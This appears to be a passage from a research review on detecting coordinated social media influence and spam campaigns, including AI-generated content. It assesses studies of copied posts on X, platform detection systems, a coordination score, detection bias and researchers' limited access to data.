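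The accounts seemed automated and disposable. The median time between an account's first and last post was less than two days, and the median gap between one account's creation and the next was 8.9 seconds. When the researchers checked with X, it had suspended 96.8 per cent of the accounts, against 22.0 per cent in a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, and if it looked for repeated text, the agreement between its suspensions and the researchers' findings is partly circular.

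The researchers also applied their rules to Japanese-language accounts over one month, and 10.7 per cent met them, compared with 63.0 per cent of the Chinese-language accounts in the same month. Some of the Japanese-language accounts may be coordinated, but the rules set no minimum length, so a greeting that thousands of people post every morning would also count as a coordinated text. Without labelled organic accounts, the researchers cannot tell how many of the 10.7 per cent were coordinated and how many were just posting common phrases.

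Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, sorted the coordinated accounts' 495 million posts into nine categories by content. The table shows the five largest, plus political claims.

| Content | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Set phrases and fragments with no message | 29.9% |
| Everyday topics such as weather and food | 23.6% |
| Offers of money, jobs and investments | 22.6% |
| Praise and good wishes | 18.3% |
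| Sexual and dating solicitation | 2.5% |
| Political claims | 0.038% |

The political share is tiny but amounts to about 188,000 posts. Two people who labelled a sample agreed only moderately with the model, and using their labels instead would change the share to 0.035 per cent.

This percentage measures volume and is a poor guide to how many campaigns are political. Three versions of one text account for 141 million posts, more than a quarter of the total, so a political campaign of a few thousand posts would barely change the percentage. The study also leaves out accounts that write mainly in Japanese, which an operation aimed at Japanese voters would presumably use.

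Payments from X may explain much of the copying. In November 2024, the coordinated accounts' posting surged five days after X began paying some users based on the engagement their posts received. Between those two events, a car attack killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, but only 3 of the accounts' 207,534 text posts contained words for the attack. Terms about the payments were seven times as common as among other Chinese-language users. Ichikawa and colleagues treat the link to payments as tentative, partly because posting by ordinary Chinese-language accounts surged at the same time. Accounts that exist to inflate engagement numbers don't need to convince readers, so they would gain little from better prose.

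Some of the spammers changed their wording, but not for each account. During a second surge, from May to July 2025, posts about an "opportunity" to make money grew from nearly nothing to 37.6 per cent of coordinated posts. The exact strings changed from month to month, but within a month huge numbers of posts used the same ones.

The study shows that crude copying was still happening on a very large scale in 2026. As Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show what share of all coordinated activity is crude, because it counts only repeated text.

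### Detection systems and what they were checked against

Platforms rarely publish how their detection systems work, but Google researchers have described one in use at "a major Online Video Platform", presumably YouTube (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*). They built it because spammers use generative AI to produce unique variations of the same material, which defeats methods that judge each item by its content. One component looks for related accounts, another recognises patterns of synthetic content, and a specially trained language model interprets new trends in spam.

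In six months the system led to the removal of 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels, an average of 2.6 each. These clusters were far smaller than most of the campaigns in the experiments. The lexical detector struggled with five planted Telegram channels, but a method that relates accounts by other traits does not depend on how many pairs of posts match.

Removals do not show whether the platform's decisions were right. The abstract gives no false-positive rate, number of successful appeals or estimate of the clusters the system missed. It reports that automation halved human review and saved about 83 hours, but does not give the period.

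In May 2026, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, proposed a score that combines four signals for a channel or community:

score = 0.25 × (H + B + R − D)

H is the average embedding similarity between messages from the same source. B measures burstiness, the tendency to post in sudden spikes. R is the overlap between the source's 100 most frequent three-word phrases and those of other sources. D is lexical diversity, which they subtract because they treat it as a sign of organic writing. Before combining the signals, they rescale each one so that the lowest-scoring source in the event being studied gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

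They tested the score on six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities during six political events. They had no labelled campaigns, so they report no precision or recall and instead checked whether the rankings were stable and easy to interpret. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first in four of the six events by their count. Stability is weak support for the score because a channel's language and house style also stay the same from one event to the next. The rescaling also guarantees that some source will rank first, even if none are coordinated.

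The individual signals respond to ordinary news coverage. One of the phrases most widely shared among channels was "president donald trump", because the method doesn't give rare phrases more weight than common ones. For the diplomacy between Trump and Ukraine, the highest-ranked source was a channel that translates reports about the war. Messages in a Reddit community on defence were very similar simply because its members use the same specialist vocabulary.

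Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, had the lowest score of the Telegram channels in every event, although its messages were the most alike in meaning in most events. It writes in Russian, so it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels, and Russian word endings raise its measured diversity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm run through ChatGPT accounts linked to the Rybar network. No other channel in the collection has a documented connection of this kind, but the connection does not establish that Rybar's own posts were coordinated or written by a model.

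Another problem is that subtracting lexical diversity would probably lower the score of a campaign that switched from copying to paraphrasing, even if its accounts coordinated just as closely. In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, paraphrased tweets had more diverse wording than copied ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis weighted the four signals equally and propose learning better weights from labelled data.

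### Campaigns that nobody has found

Like the accounts in Twitter's archive, these cases partly reflect the methods used to find them. Goldstein and Lohn warned that campaigns that are easy to catch may not represent the rest. Suppose investigators catch 60 per cent of 50 campaigns that copy their text. The table shows two possible numbers of campaigns that vary their wording.

| | Campaigns that vary wording | Share caught | Known cases that vary wording | Known cases that copy |
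|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 50 | 10% | 5 | 30 |
| Second possibility | 500 | 1% | 5 | 30 |

Investigators could find 5 campaigns with varied wording and 30 with copied wording whether half of all campaigns vary their wording or ten in eleven do. The first would be true if they were 6 times as likely to catch a copied campaign as a varied one, and the second if they were 60 times as likely. Finding more campaigns in the same way would not show which is right, because investigators would still not know how likely they are to catch each kind.

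Comparing two independent lists of campaigns could in principle give an estimate of the total number. Suppose that social media platforms know of 30 campaigns, AI companies know of 20, and 10 are on both lists. The platforms have found half of the AI companies' campaigns. If they have also found half of all campaigns, there are about 60 in total. The method assumes that every campaign is equally likely to be on a given list. Careless campaigns are probably more likely to be on both, which would make the estimate too low. A campaign that runs an open model on its own computers can never appear on an AI company's list.

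Only some campaigns are detected, and only some of those are published. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel and says they "aren't typical misuse". Goldstein and Lohn note that intelligence agencies may be most willing to disclose an adversary's operation during a crisis. A rise in published cases may therefore reflect more use of language models, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

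### Who can check the findings

Outside researchers can rarely repeat these investigations. Twitter used to publish the posts of removed campaigns, which made the earlier tests possible. Ichikawa and colleagues had an unusually complete archive, but they cannot inspect the classifier X used to identify Japanese posts. The TikTok researchers could not study reposts, partly because TikTok's research interface gave them limited access. They collected comments with an outside tool, which can fail when a video is gone or its owner has been suspended.

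Antonakaki and Ioannidis left X out of their May 2026 study because access was restricted. For Reddit, they used the site's public search, which does not reliably return posts older than about six months and returned nothing for four of their six events. They also left out private Telegram channels and groups.

AI companies hold the evidence that would best identify reworded posts, and outsiders cannot examine it. OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, so other researchers cannot easily look for more work by the same seven invented journalists. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. X also hides a suspended account's posts from the public, and it suspended at least 70 of the PromptPasta accounts while Alethea was still investigating them.
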